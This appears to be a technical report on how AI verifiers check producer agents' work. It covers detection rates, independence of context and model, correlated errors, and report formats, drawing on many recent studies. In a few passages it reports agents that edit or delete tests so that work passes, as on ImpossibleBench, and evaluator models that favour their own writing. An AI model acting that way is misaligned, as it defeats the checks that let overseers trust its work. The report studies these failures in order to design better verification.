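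The evidence on factual questions is mixed. Song and colleagues found that checking improved trivia answers by less than one percentage point at every model size. They argue that a model either learned a fact or did not, so checking adds nothing. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a large gap between answering and checking with newer models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

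The source of the wrong answers probably explains part of the difference. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, so every wrong answer was plausible enough for that model to produce. Davidson and colleagues made up the wrong scores. A verifier running on the same model as the producer is in the less favorable position, like the models in Song and colleagues' study.

Davidson and colleagues also trained eight small models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, so an agent can check some facts that it could not have supplied. When the researchers changed a fact and continued training, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. Larger commercial models had a similar weakness with weekly music charts. They rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably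 than a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later. A verifier that checks a report from memory could easily accept an outdated figure, such as last quarter's.

### Checking work beyond the verifier's own ability

Judging a financial analysis is much harder than recognizing a basketball score. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the answers. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the right one.

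The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, depending on whether it had answered the question correctly itself. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
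| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

One of the questions shows how this can happen. A company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. What expense should it record for 2023? The correct figure is $7,875, nine months' share of the $21,000 total. A judge that would itself answer $3,000, the amount paid in 2023, will tend to prefer an answer with the same mistake. Writing its own solution first would only give it a wrong reference to compare with.

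GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones can answer many more questions of this kind. But later tests on other tasks also found that models that are better at solving problems tend to be better at checking solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports this as a general pattern. It also found that models gained little from checking their own solutions, and that a verifier from a different model family often helped more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges underestimate the accuracy of models that are more accurate than the judges themselves.

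In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, checking ability rose steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but on easy problems the better solvers had little or no advantage in checking. As problems got harder, the verifiers rejected more of the correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they caught did not change consistently. A developer who gives a verifier work beyond its ability should therefore expect it to reject more sound work as well as miss defects.

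Defenders of specialized detectors can reply that a verifier does not have to rely on its own knowledge. The last row of the table supports this, since an expert's answer made GPT-4o a good judge of questions that it could not answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better with the experts' answers than GPT-4o could without them. But an expert's answer is more help than a verifier usually gets, because it gives the judge the solution. A quotation, a calculation or a test run supplies only part of what the verifier lacks, and the verifier has to know what to look up or run.

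The reference also has to be correct. When the researchers introduced mistakes into the expert answers they gave the judges, the judges did worse than with no reference. References can also contain accidental errors. Of the 40 added questions, 15 came with AI-written reference answers that were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, and the researchers had to rewrite them.

A verifier may also need less ability to answer a narrower question. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) divides the grading of a mathematical proof among five judges, one for the final answer and four for different aspects of the reasoning. Together the judges matched human labels closely, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 0.93, but they still struggled where grading required deeper mathematical understanding. Song and colleagues also found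 that combining checks helped. For the largest Qwen-2 model they tested, three ways of asking for a verdict each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it to about 3.7.

Test runs are especially valuable because models can invent convincing accounts of what a program does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a critic that rejected a correct program after tracing it by hand. The critic skipped a line that lowers a counter at the end of each round, and concluded that the program would output −1 instead of 3. When the producer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program once would have shown that it outputs 3.

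Tests can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues used AI reviewers to audit BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The first automated pass flagged problems with the tests or the specification in 57% of the tasks. In one task, the specification included both the first and last day of a date range, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates. The test required nine, so a verifier that relied on it would reject a correct program.

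### Re-deriving, deferring and accepting the framing

Elasky and colleagues also studied how critics reach their verdicts, which bears on the claim that a detector need not redo the work. In their experiments, a model solves a task, and the same model, acting as critic, then reads the solution and argues that it is correct or incorrect. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether to accept the solution.

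The study used 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

The paper reports how often each critic accepted and rejected correct and incorrect solutions, and the two rates in the table can be calculated from those figures.

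| Critic | Task | Solved when working alone | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 62.5% | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 73.7% | 73% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 67.7% | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 65.2% | 63% | 16% |

All five models were right more often as critics than as solvers, with 76% to 91% of their verdicts correct. They therefore did better than a critic that agreed with every solution, which would have scored about the same as the solver. But two of the models still missed about half of the incorrect solutions.

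To find out what separated the good verdicts from the bad ones, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and label the behavior in them. Three of the behaviors matter most here:

- **Re-deriving** means doing some of the work independently, for example by working out the rule of a puzzle from its examples, tracing the code, or constructing a counterexample.
- **Deferring** means repeating what another participant claimed as if that were a check. The paper calls this a shortcut.
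- **Accepting the framing** means taking over the producer's rule or way of dividing up the problem, and checking the solution against that instead of against the task.

Critics re-derived something in 95–100% of the reviews that reached the correct verdict. When they endorsed a wrong solution, they had accepted the producer's framing 85–100% of the time.

In one puzzle, the producer described the answer as four copies of the input grid, one in each quarter and some of them flipped. A judge accepted this description, compared rows of the answer with it, and found that they matched. The answer had 165 wrong cells. The judge never checked the description against the puzzle's worked examples, one of which contradicted it. Accepting the framing is harder to notice than deferring because the verifier carries out real checks and reports real matches.

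Deferring was more common among the weaker judges. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed cases where its verdict was correct. That share fell to 16–31% when it could read a critic's opinion. The critic's opinion did not improve the verdicts of gpt-oss-20B or the other weak judge, Qwen3-4B, but the three judges that kept checking for themselves did improve.

These percentages may be unreliable because a single AI model did the labeling and nobody compared its labels with human ones. The model also received different instructions for correct and incorrect verdicts, so hindsight may have affected its labels. The re-deriving category includes critics that solved the whole task again and compared the results, so the study does not show how much of the work a critic has to redo. Re-deriving also does not guarantee a correct verdict, since the critic that forgot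 the counter had traced the program step by step.

### Redoing chosen steps

A detector has to redo some of the work, starting from the specification, but not all of it. One of the programming problems shows how little can be enough. The program is given a number of points and a target total. It must connect the points into a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single root, so that the sizes of all the branches add up to the target. Each point counts as the start of a branch made up of itself and everything below it. If no such tree exists, the program must answer "No."

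The producer's program output "No" if the target was smaller than the number of points or larger than the largest possible total, which it calculated correctly. A judge working without a critic accepted the program after checking the three examples in the problem statement and a trivial case with two points, all of which worked.

When a critic took part, it asked for the smallest possible total, which occurs when every other point connects directly to the root. With three points, the root's branch has size 3 and the other two have size 1, so the total is 5. A target of 3 is therefore impossible, but the program would accept it because 3 is not smaller than the number of points. The judge worked through this case and correctly rejected the program.

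The critic and the judge re-derived one fact, the smallest possible total, and tested the program where that fact mattered. Neither wrote another program. For the telephone lease, the equivalent step would be working out from the contract how many months fall in 2023. For the bank's loan-loss allowance, it would be dividing the allowance by total loans at each date.

A verifier that redoes the task has to finish all of it before it can compare results. A verifier that looks for defects reads the work first, chooses the steps where an error would change the outcome, and can stop at the first contradiction, which is also its evidence of the defect. It therefore usually has less to do, but this doesn't settle whether checking is a better use of money than another attempt at the task.

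Reading the work first also reintroduces the risk that the detector will accept its framing. The detector can reduce this risk by working out what the specification requires at a step before reading the producer's argument for that step. It may still overlook something missing from the work, which is one reason the VADE inspectors missed about a third of the defects that reproduction had exposed.

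A critic can also make a mistake when comparing its answer with the producer's. On another puzzle, a critic worked out the correct rule and predicted a row identical to the producer's, but then misread one 6 in the producer's row as a 7 and rejected a correct solution. A few lines of code could have compared the two rows correctly.

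## What independence between producer and verifier means

A verifier that works through a step itself can still make the producer's mistake. If both agents treat a lease expense as the cash the company paid that year, the verifier will derive the same wrong figure and approve it. A verifier is *independent* of a producer if it catches that producer's mistakes as often as it catches other producers' mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore treats independence as a property of the producer-verifier pair. The same verifier may be independent of one producer and share most of its blind spots with another.

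### Five kinds of independence

A producer and a verifier can make the same mistake because they read the same conversation, relied on the same documents, learned from the same training data, or both benefit when the work passes. Each cause requires a different kind of separation.

| Independence of | What it requires | Shared error it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The verifier has not seen the producer's conversation, reasoning or earlier drafts | Early guesses that the producer came to treat as settled | The same model may make the same guess again |
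| Information | The producer does not choose what the verifier can consult, and the verifier plans its checks before reading the work | Omissions in the producer's evidence, and tests that copy the work's reading of the specification | Errors in sources that both agents use |
| Model | The verifier runs on a different model | Mistakes specific to one model's training | Mistakes common to many models |
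| Objective | The verifier gains nothing when the work passes | Leniency toward work that both agents are trying to finish | Honest mistakes |
| Authority over acceptance | The producer cannot change the tests or overrule the verdict | Work that passes because someone weakened the check | Mistakes in the check itself |

A verifier that starts in a fresh session has an independent context, but it lacks independent information if the producer chose its documents. For example, the producer may have left out the bank's loan totals.

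Authority matters because a correct verdict is useless if the producer can get around it. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, on designing computer chips with AI agents, Wang (2026) warns of an agent that repairs its own test until the design passes. The test may be wrong, but changing it also changes what the work has to achieve, so Wang wants a separate review of the change. Sion and April point to ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their specifications. An agent can pass only by taking a shortcut, and some did, for example by deleting tests.

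Sion and April group the kinds of independence differently, following the IEEE standard for independent verification. Technical independence covers context and model. Managerial independence means that the producer's own loop does not start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence replaces the standard's financial independence. A verifier that is rewarded whenever the software ships lacks incentive independence, because it has the same incentive as the producer.

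### The chance that a defect escapes

A defect escapes if the producer makes it and the verifier then misses it:

P(escape) = P(defect) × P(miss, given the defect)

Suppose 20% of drafts contain a defect and the verifier misses 20% of those. Then 4% of drafts (0.20 × 0.20) go out with an undetected defect. If the verifier instead shares the blind spots that led to the producer's defects, and misses 60% of the defective drafts, that figure rises to 12%.

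A developer who tested this verifier on defects from other sources might measure a miss rate of 20% and expect 4% of drafts to contain defects that it misses. To expose the problem, Ghanem proposes dividing the verifier's miss rate on the producer's own defects by its miss rate on defects the producer had no part in. Here the ratio is 60% ÷ 20% = 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and the ratio can be below 1 if the verifier is strongest where the producer is weakest.

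A verifier with a worse overall record can therefore be the better choice. One that misses 35% of defects, regardless of the producer, would miss defects in 7% of drafts, compared with 12% for the verifier that shares the producer's blind spots.

### Why repeating a check has a limit

Running a verifier several times helps only with defects that it sometimes catches. Suppose a verifier never catches 10% of defects and, on each pass, misses a random 20% of the rest. Each pass also wrongly flags a random 5% of sound work, and the developer rejects anything that any pass flags.

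| Passes | Defects missed | Sound work that survives every pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 95% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 86% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 77% |

The second pass helps a lot here. After five passes, almost all the defects still missed are invisible ones, which no voting rule can catch, and the developer has rejected nearly a quarter of the sound work. Requiring three of the five passes to agree would cut the false alarms to about 0.1%, but the verifier would then miss about 15% of the defects.

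Real errors rarely divide neatly into random and permanent ones. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulates the cases in between. It compares a single check with a majority vote of five, keeping the first check's error rate at 35% and varying how closely the five checks' errors are related. Voting raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of defective work caught and the share of sound work passed) by 11 percentage points when the errors were independent and by 5 when the checks shared a cause of error in their prompt. When the errors coincided almost completely, voting lowered it by about 1 point.

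Tests by the developer Paddo (2026), reported in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, give an idea of what a permanent blind spot looks like. Coding models redid real changes to a company's software and were graded with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Anthropic's Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A fifth run of Opus would probably have failed too. On another change, every model from every company failed.

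### What a fresh context adds

Sion and April tested independence of context and of model in one experiment, and registered their two main hypotheses before running it. They used three small web services, which handled documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves and had other AI models write the other two. Each service came with a specification of ten requirements, a correct reference program, and a set of seeded defects, 46 in all. Each defect was a small edit to the reference program that passed a few basic tests but failed a larger hidden set.

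The producer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the basic tests, and wrote a program and its own tests. Verifiers in fresh contexts then wrote tests under four conditions. In the first, they saw only the specification. In the second, they also saw the program. In the third, they wrote a first set of tests from the specification before they could read the program. The fourth repeated the third with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the verifier. After writing its tests, each verifier received up to six altered versions of the program that those tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them.

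The researchers repeated everything five times for each service. The table shows the share of seeded defects that each set of tests caught.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 defects) | Room booking (17) | Equipment loans (15) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh Claude, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh Claude, specification and program | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
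| Fresh Claude, specification first, then program | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Fresh GPT-5.5, specification first, then program | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The first registered hypothesis was that the two-step Claude verifier would catch more defects than the producer's tests. Its detection rate was higher for 11 of the 46 defects, lower for one and equal for the other 34, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). On the equipment service, both caught the same 14 of 15 defects in every run, which left little room for improvement.

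The producer's programs passed all the hidden tests in all 15 runs, so the experiment does not show that a fresh context corrects a producer's misunderstanding. The producer had no misunderstanding to correct, but its own tests were not thorough. It would handle a subtle rule correctly, such as tying payment keys to the customer instead of the login session, and then write no test for it. The fresh verifier tested such rules more often.

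The fresh verifier also did more work. The two-step procedure used about 126,000 additional tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) per run, and the verifier could use the altered programs to see where its tests were weak. The producer had neither the altered programs nor an equivalent budget to extend its tests in its own conversation. Some of the 10-point gain may therefore come from the extra work rather than the fresh context.

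Verifiers that read the program before writing any tests caught slightly more defects than those that never saw it. But starting with the specification alone helped verifiers raise questions. Fresh Claude verifiers that started this way asked in 8 of 10 runs whether an empty payment key is valid, while those that had the program from the start never did. A verifier that can see how the program treats an empty key may not notice that the specification doesn't cover the case.

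The second registered hypothesis was that Claude and GPT-5.5 would differ as verifiers, in either direction. Claude had the higher detection rate for 13 defects and GPT-5.5 for none, so a verifier from another company caught no more than the producer's own tests had. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they cannot separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens per run. A more capable or persistent outside model might have done better.

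The researchers' software also had a defect. It called every test function without arguments, so it recorded a failure for any test written to take a list of inputs. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. They had left invalid tests out of the detection rates, so the error put the verifiers at a disadvantage, and both conclusions held when they ran the tests properly. A producer alerted them to the defect when it received the supposed failures, refused to change its program and explained what was wrong with the test calls.

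The error had a larger effect on release decisions. Under a rule that any failing test blocks a release, the two-step Claude verifier blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. With the tests running properly, it still blocked one in 8 of 15. Under 1% of its tests were themselves wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release.

### A critic that remembers

A mathematics experiment in *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how a long conversation can affect a verifier. In its system, an author agent writes and revises a proof and a critic looks for gaps and errors, both running on GPT-5.5-Pro. The critic usually keeps its conversation between rounds so that it can follow the author's progress, but the system resets it every three rounds. When a critic with a history accepts a proof, a fresh critic examines it again, and the system returns the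 proof only if the fresh critic also accepts it.

The system took part in FirstProof, a challenge of ten research problems with no public solutions. On one problem, the critic with a history accepted the proof in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected it each time. Human referees later judged the submitted proof incomplete. The two critics used the same model and tools, so the history is the most likely reason for the difference. Perhaps a critic that has asked for certain repairs judges the next version by whether it contains them. But the seven rounds were on successive versions of one proof, so they are weaker evidence than seven separate problems would be.

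Fresh critics also made mistakes. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again. The model identified roughly the right weak point but called for only minor revisions. It recognized how serious the gap was after seeing a human solution. Here the critic lacked knowledge, which a new session does not supply. On a third problem, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

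Fresh critics also share the author's reading of the problem. Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 further open problems from mathematicians, and experts reviewed 21 of the results. The reviewers found no false proofs among the results that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two results correctly solved an easier problem than the mathematician had meant. A critic that reads the problem as the proof's author does will find nothing wrong with such a proof, so only someone who knows the intended meaning can catch the mistake.

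The whole system solved 6 of the 9 FirstProof problems analyzed, at about $350 per problem. (A tenth problem had no submission because of technical failures.) A single query to GPT-5.5-Pro solved 4 of the same 9 at about $12 per problem, so the system's two additional solutions cost roughly $1,500 each. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the critic, because the system could also consult other models, run calculations and revise its proofs over many rounds, and GPT-5.5-Pro was not given further attempts on the same $350 budget.

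### The case for a second model

A new session of the same model keeps any blind spots that came from its training. The model may also favor work that resembles its own. Ghanem cites research in which models used as evaluators recognized and favored text they had written. Removing the author's name or starting a new session might not prevent this, because the model can still recognize the style.

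Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

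Pairing models from different companies reduced shared errors only modestly. After adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the first collection, and about 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and sharing a wrong answer to an exam question isn't quite the same as overlooking the same defect. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a reviewer from another company is independent.

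Paddo's own records look more favorable to a second model. In the developer's workflow, Claude reviews each code change first, and then a model from another company may review it. Claude checks the second model's findings against the code and discards the ones it considers false. Over five weeks in September and October 2026, the second model did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already passed. In 29 of them, it found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug counted a refund twice after the payment service timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

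Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found something serious. Some code had changed between the two reviews, so the first review could not have caught every bug. Claude had also been running at a medium effort setting. Above all, the log has no control group in which a second fresh Claude session reviewed the same changes. A second review by any model finds some of what the first missed, so the log can't be used to measure how much the different model added.

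*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) made that comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and separate sessions planted five errors in each. Various models then reviewed the work. A program matched their reports to the planted errors, mostly by location and keywords. The bottom two rows of the table leave out one piece because a review of it failed.

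| Two reviews in fresh contexts | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (57%) |

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found clearly more defects than two reviews by Claude, but not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer of this material. Sion and April's experiment had the same problem separating provider from ability, though there the stronger verifier was on the other side.

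Some evidence suggests that the models also looked at different things. Two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of the planted errors that either found, while Claude and a model from another company shared 37–46%. Claude in a fresh context and Claude in its original conversation shared about 60%, so changing the context alone seems to have had little effect on which errors Claude found. It also had little effect on the overall score, which fits poorly with the seven wrong acceptances in *ProofCouncil*.

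The records behind these numbers have serious weaknesses. Song could not check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output and excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. In the run used for the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, but the matching program compared their keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have scored Claude too low.

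A second model can also introduce a new kind of false alarm. In Song's experiment, 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from outside models apparently involved a reviewer claiming that a feature or tool did not exist when the reviewer was just unfamiliar with it. A weak outside model is also a poor substitute for a fresh session of a strong model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer in the experiment, found 20% of the planted errors when given the requirements, compared with 27% for Claude in a fresh context.

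Sion and April replaced the Claude verifier with an outside one, while Song and paddo kept Claude and added an outside reviewer. A model that is worse overall can still be a useful addition if it catches different defects. The evidence therefore supports starting with the most capable verifier available, in a fresh context. If the budget allows a second review, a capable model from another company is probably a better choice than the same model again, though developers would need to check this on defects from their own work.

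### Separately written programs that fail together

In the 1970s, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. This works very well if the programs fail independently. If each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts the experiment. Without communicating with one another, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

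Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 0.1) lie almost on a straight line. A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 125. A program that uses the larger circle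 will report that the points do not fit when they do.

Using a different agent or programming language often did not prevent the mistake. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. A vote removes mistakes that only one member makes, so redundancy can be useful without complete independence. But the groups' remaining failures were mistakes that at least two members shared.

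Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem uses a model of this effect that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed for human programmers. Let b be the chance that the producer makes a defect on a given task, and t the chance that the verifier misses it. If b and t both vary from task to task, the average chance of escape is

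P(escape) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for the producer also tend to be hard for the verifier. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard:

| | Producer makes a defect (b) | Verifier misses it (t) | Defect escapes (b × t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 12% |

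Multiplying the producer's average defect rate by the verifier's average miss rate gives 8%, but a defect escapes on 12% of the tasks. The extra 4 percentage points are the covariance between the two rates, which arises because three quarters of the defects occur on the hard tasks, where the verifier is weakest. This can happen even if neither agent has copied the other and they run on unrelated models.

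Shared training can add to this effect. Ghanem notes that two companies may have the separate staff, management and budgets that the IEEE standard requires and still use the same model. Changing the verification method can help more than changing the company that does the verification. A program that recalculates every total in a report, or one that tests software with random inputs, does not share a language model's biases. However, such a program can find only the kinds of defect it covers, and someone still has to decide what the correct result is.

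### Mistakes that begin with the specification

If the specification is wrong, a producer and a verifier can be independent in every respect and still approve the wrong work. Sion and April distinguish four gaps between what people want and what software does in use:

- The *requirement gap* lies between what people want and what the specification states.
- The *conformance gap* lies between the specification and the program.
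- The *evaluation gap* lies between the specification and the tests that the producer can see. A program may pass those tests and still violate the specification.
- The *model gap* lies between the conditions that developers assumed and those in which the software actually runs.

A verifier that compares the program with the specification can close only the conformance gap. Hiding some tests from the producer addresses the evaluation gap. Closing the other two gaps depends on people and on experience after release. Sion and April therefore propose that a person approve a *verification contract* before the producer starts. For each requirement, the contract lists what the verifier must demonstrate, what evidence will count, and any questions the specification leaves open. The producer cannot adjust these claims to suit its program, because the program does not exist yet.

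An agent may draft the contract, but it might not raise every important question. For the document service, where users may read only the documents they own, the researchers' sample contract includes the question of whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. Neither the producer nor any of the verifiers raised this question in the experiment.

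## What counts as a reported defect, and how a verifier is made to look for one

Once a person has approved what the work must achieve, a verifier can look for places where the work falls short. Its reports must be specific enough for the producer to act on and for someone else to confirm.

### The parts of a usable report

A usable report gives the defect's location, the requirement that the work violates, why it fails, the consequence, and a witness, meaning a concrete case that demonstrates the failure. If the payment service records each transaction before it looks up the idempotency key, two verifiers might both notice the problem but report it very differently.

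| | Vague report | Usable report |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The retry logic | The line that records the transaction, which runs before the key lookup |
| Requirement | Good practice for payments | Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction |
| Why it fails | It may not be robust | When the service looks up the key, it has already recorded the retry as a new payment |
| Consequence | It could cause problems | The customer pays twice if the first reply gets lost |
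| Witness | None | Send a payment, drop the reply, and send it again with the same key. There should be one transaction, but there are two |

The vague report concerns a real defect, but the same words would also fit a service that handles retries perfectly.

The requirement needs particular care because a verifier can make one up. *Veritas*, a paper on a system that generates verifiers for agent tasks, describes an airline customer who asks to use her full free baggage allowance. The booking agent correctly gave her one free bag, which the airline's policy grants to silver members like her. A verifier written by Claude Code without the Veritas system's additions rejected the booking because it assumed that basic economy tickets include no free bags. The agent that wrote the verifier had not seen the policy, so it would have had no rule to quote if it had been required to quote the one it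 was enforcing.

### When a report is valid

Marro and colleagues, whose models criticize one another's mathematics, define a valid report formally. A *critique* is a claim together with a witness *w*. An adjudicator *V* examines the witness against the question *q* and the answer *a*, within a budget *B* of time or computation, and returns one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. The critique is valid if

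Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD

The definition depends on the adjudicator's budget for checking, but not on who made the claim or how confident they were. A witness that takes a week to check is not valid for an adjudicator with an hour, even if the defect is real.

The definition also requires the adjudicator to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. With a sound adjudicator, one valid critique of an error proves that the answer is wrong. If nobody produces a valid critique, the answer may still be wrong, because the result applies only to those critics, that adjudicator and that budget. Real adjudicators, whether people or panels of models, are only approximately sound.

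Marro and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, each with its own kind of witness:

- An *incorrectness* claim identifies a specific error in the answer. The two payment requests in the table are a witness.
- An *ill-posedness* claim identifies a flaw in the question, such as a contradiction or an ambiguity that changes the answer. Two incompatible readings can serve as the witness. For the payment service, one reading might accept an empty idempotency key and the other reject it.
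- An *obscurity* claim identifies a gap that prevents anyone from checking the answer with reasonable effort. An example is a producer's statement that retries are safe on several servers at once, with no explanation or test.

Distinguishing incorrectness, obscurity and ill-posedness claims matters because they call for different responses. In the ranking of models, a valid ill-posedness claim removes the question instead of counting against the answer. In a pipeline, incorrectness and obscurity claims would normally go back to the producer, and an ill-posedness claim would go to whoever wrote the specification.

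### Asking for a verdict and demanding faults

A verifier asked "Is this correct?" can follow the producer's argument and answer "yes" without testing anything. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. It also reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws.

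Requiring a verifier to find faults causes the opposite error. An instruction such as "find three bugs" leaves no acceptable way to report that the work is sound, so a model that follows it fills the list with trivial or invented bugs.

Asking for more comments has a drawback even without a quota. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to criticize code. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention a particular real bug, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one.

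A plain request for a verdict can also make a verifier reject sound work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had the model gpt-oss-120b judge complete solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. With a single judgment per solution, the model rejected more than 10% of the correct solutions on average. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on sound work as well as defective work.

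A better instruction is to list every defect that the verifier can demonstrate, and to return an empty list if it finds none. This gives the verifier a reason to search without requiring it to find something.

### Reporting rules for a detector

Nie and colleagues designed a system called OSVerify that divides the checking of mathematical proofs between two roles. A *proposer* searches for possible errors, and a *validator* then examines each one. The proposer's instructions ask for concrete errors and allow an empty list. They also set four conditions for every error it reports:

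- **Quote the text.** The proposer must quote the passage it challenges, and address what the passage actually claims, under the same assumptions. It may refer to the whole solution if the problem is that something is missing.
- **Show the failure.** It must explain why the claim is false or the step doesn't follow. If a justification is missing, it has to name what remains unproved. "Not shown" is not enough.
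- **Trace the impact.** It must connect the error to a required conclusion. A mistake in an optional remark does not count.
- **Drop trivial gaps.** It should ignore typos, routine algebra and anything else that a competent reader could fill in without a new idea.

The proposer is also instructed to prefer one strong report to several vague ones. It reports a doubtful step if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not justify it by standard methods.

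For the payment service, these rules would keep the report about the double charge and drop a complaint about an unclear variable name. They would also drop a complaint that the program never explains its retry logic, unless the specification requires an explanation.

A short report can be decisive, as in an example from the researchers' test data. One problem concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. One solution included the claim that such a division always consists of parallel strips. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the bottom half then cut vertically through the middle. The vertical cut ends at the center of the square, where the two lower pieces each have a corner. The upper piece has no corner there because the point is in the middle of its bottom edge. So no three pieces share a corner, but the pieces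 are not parallel strips.

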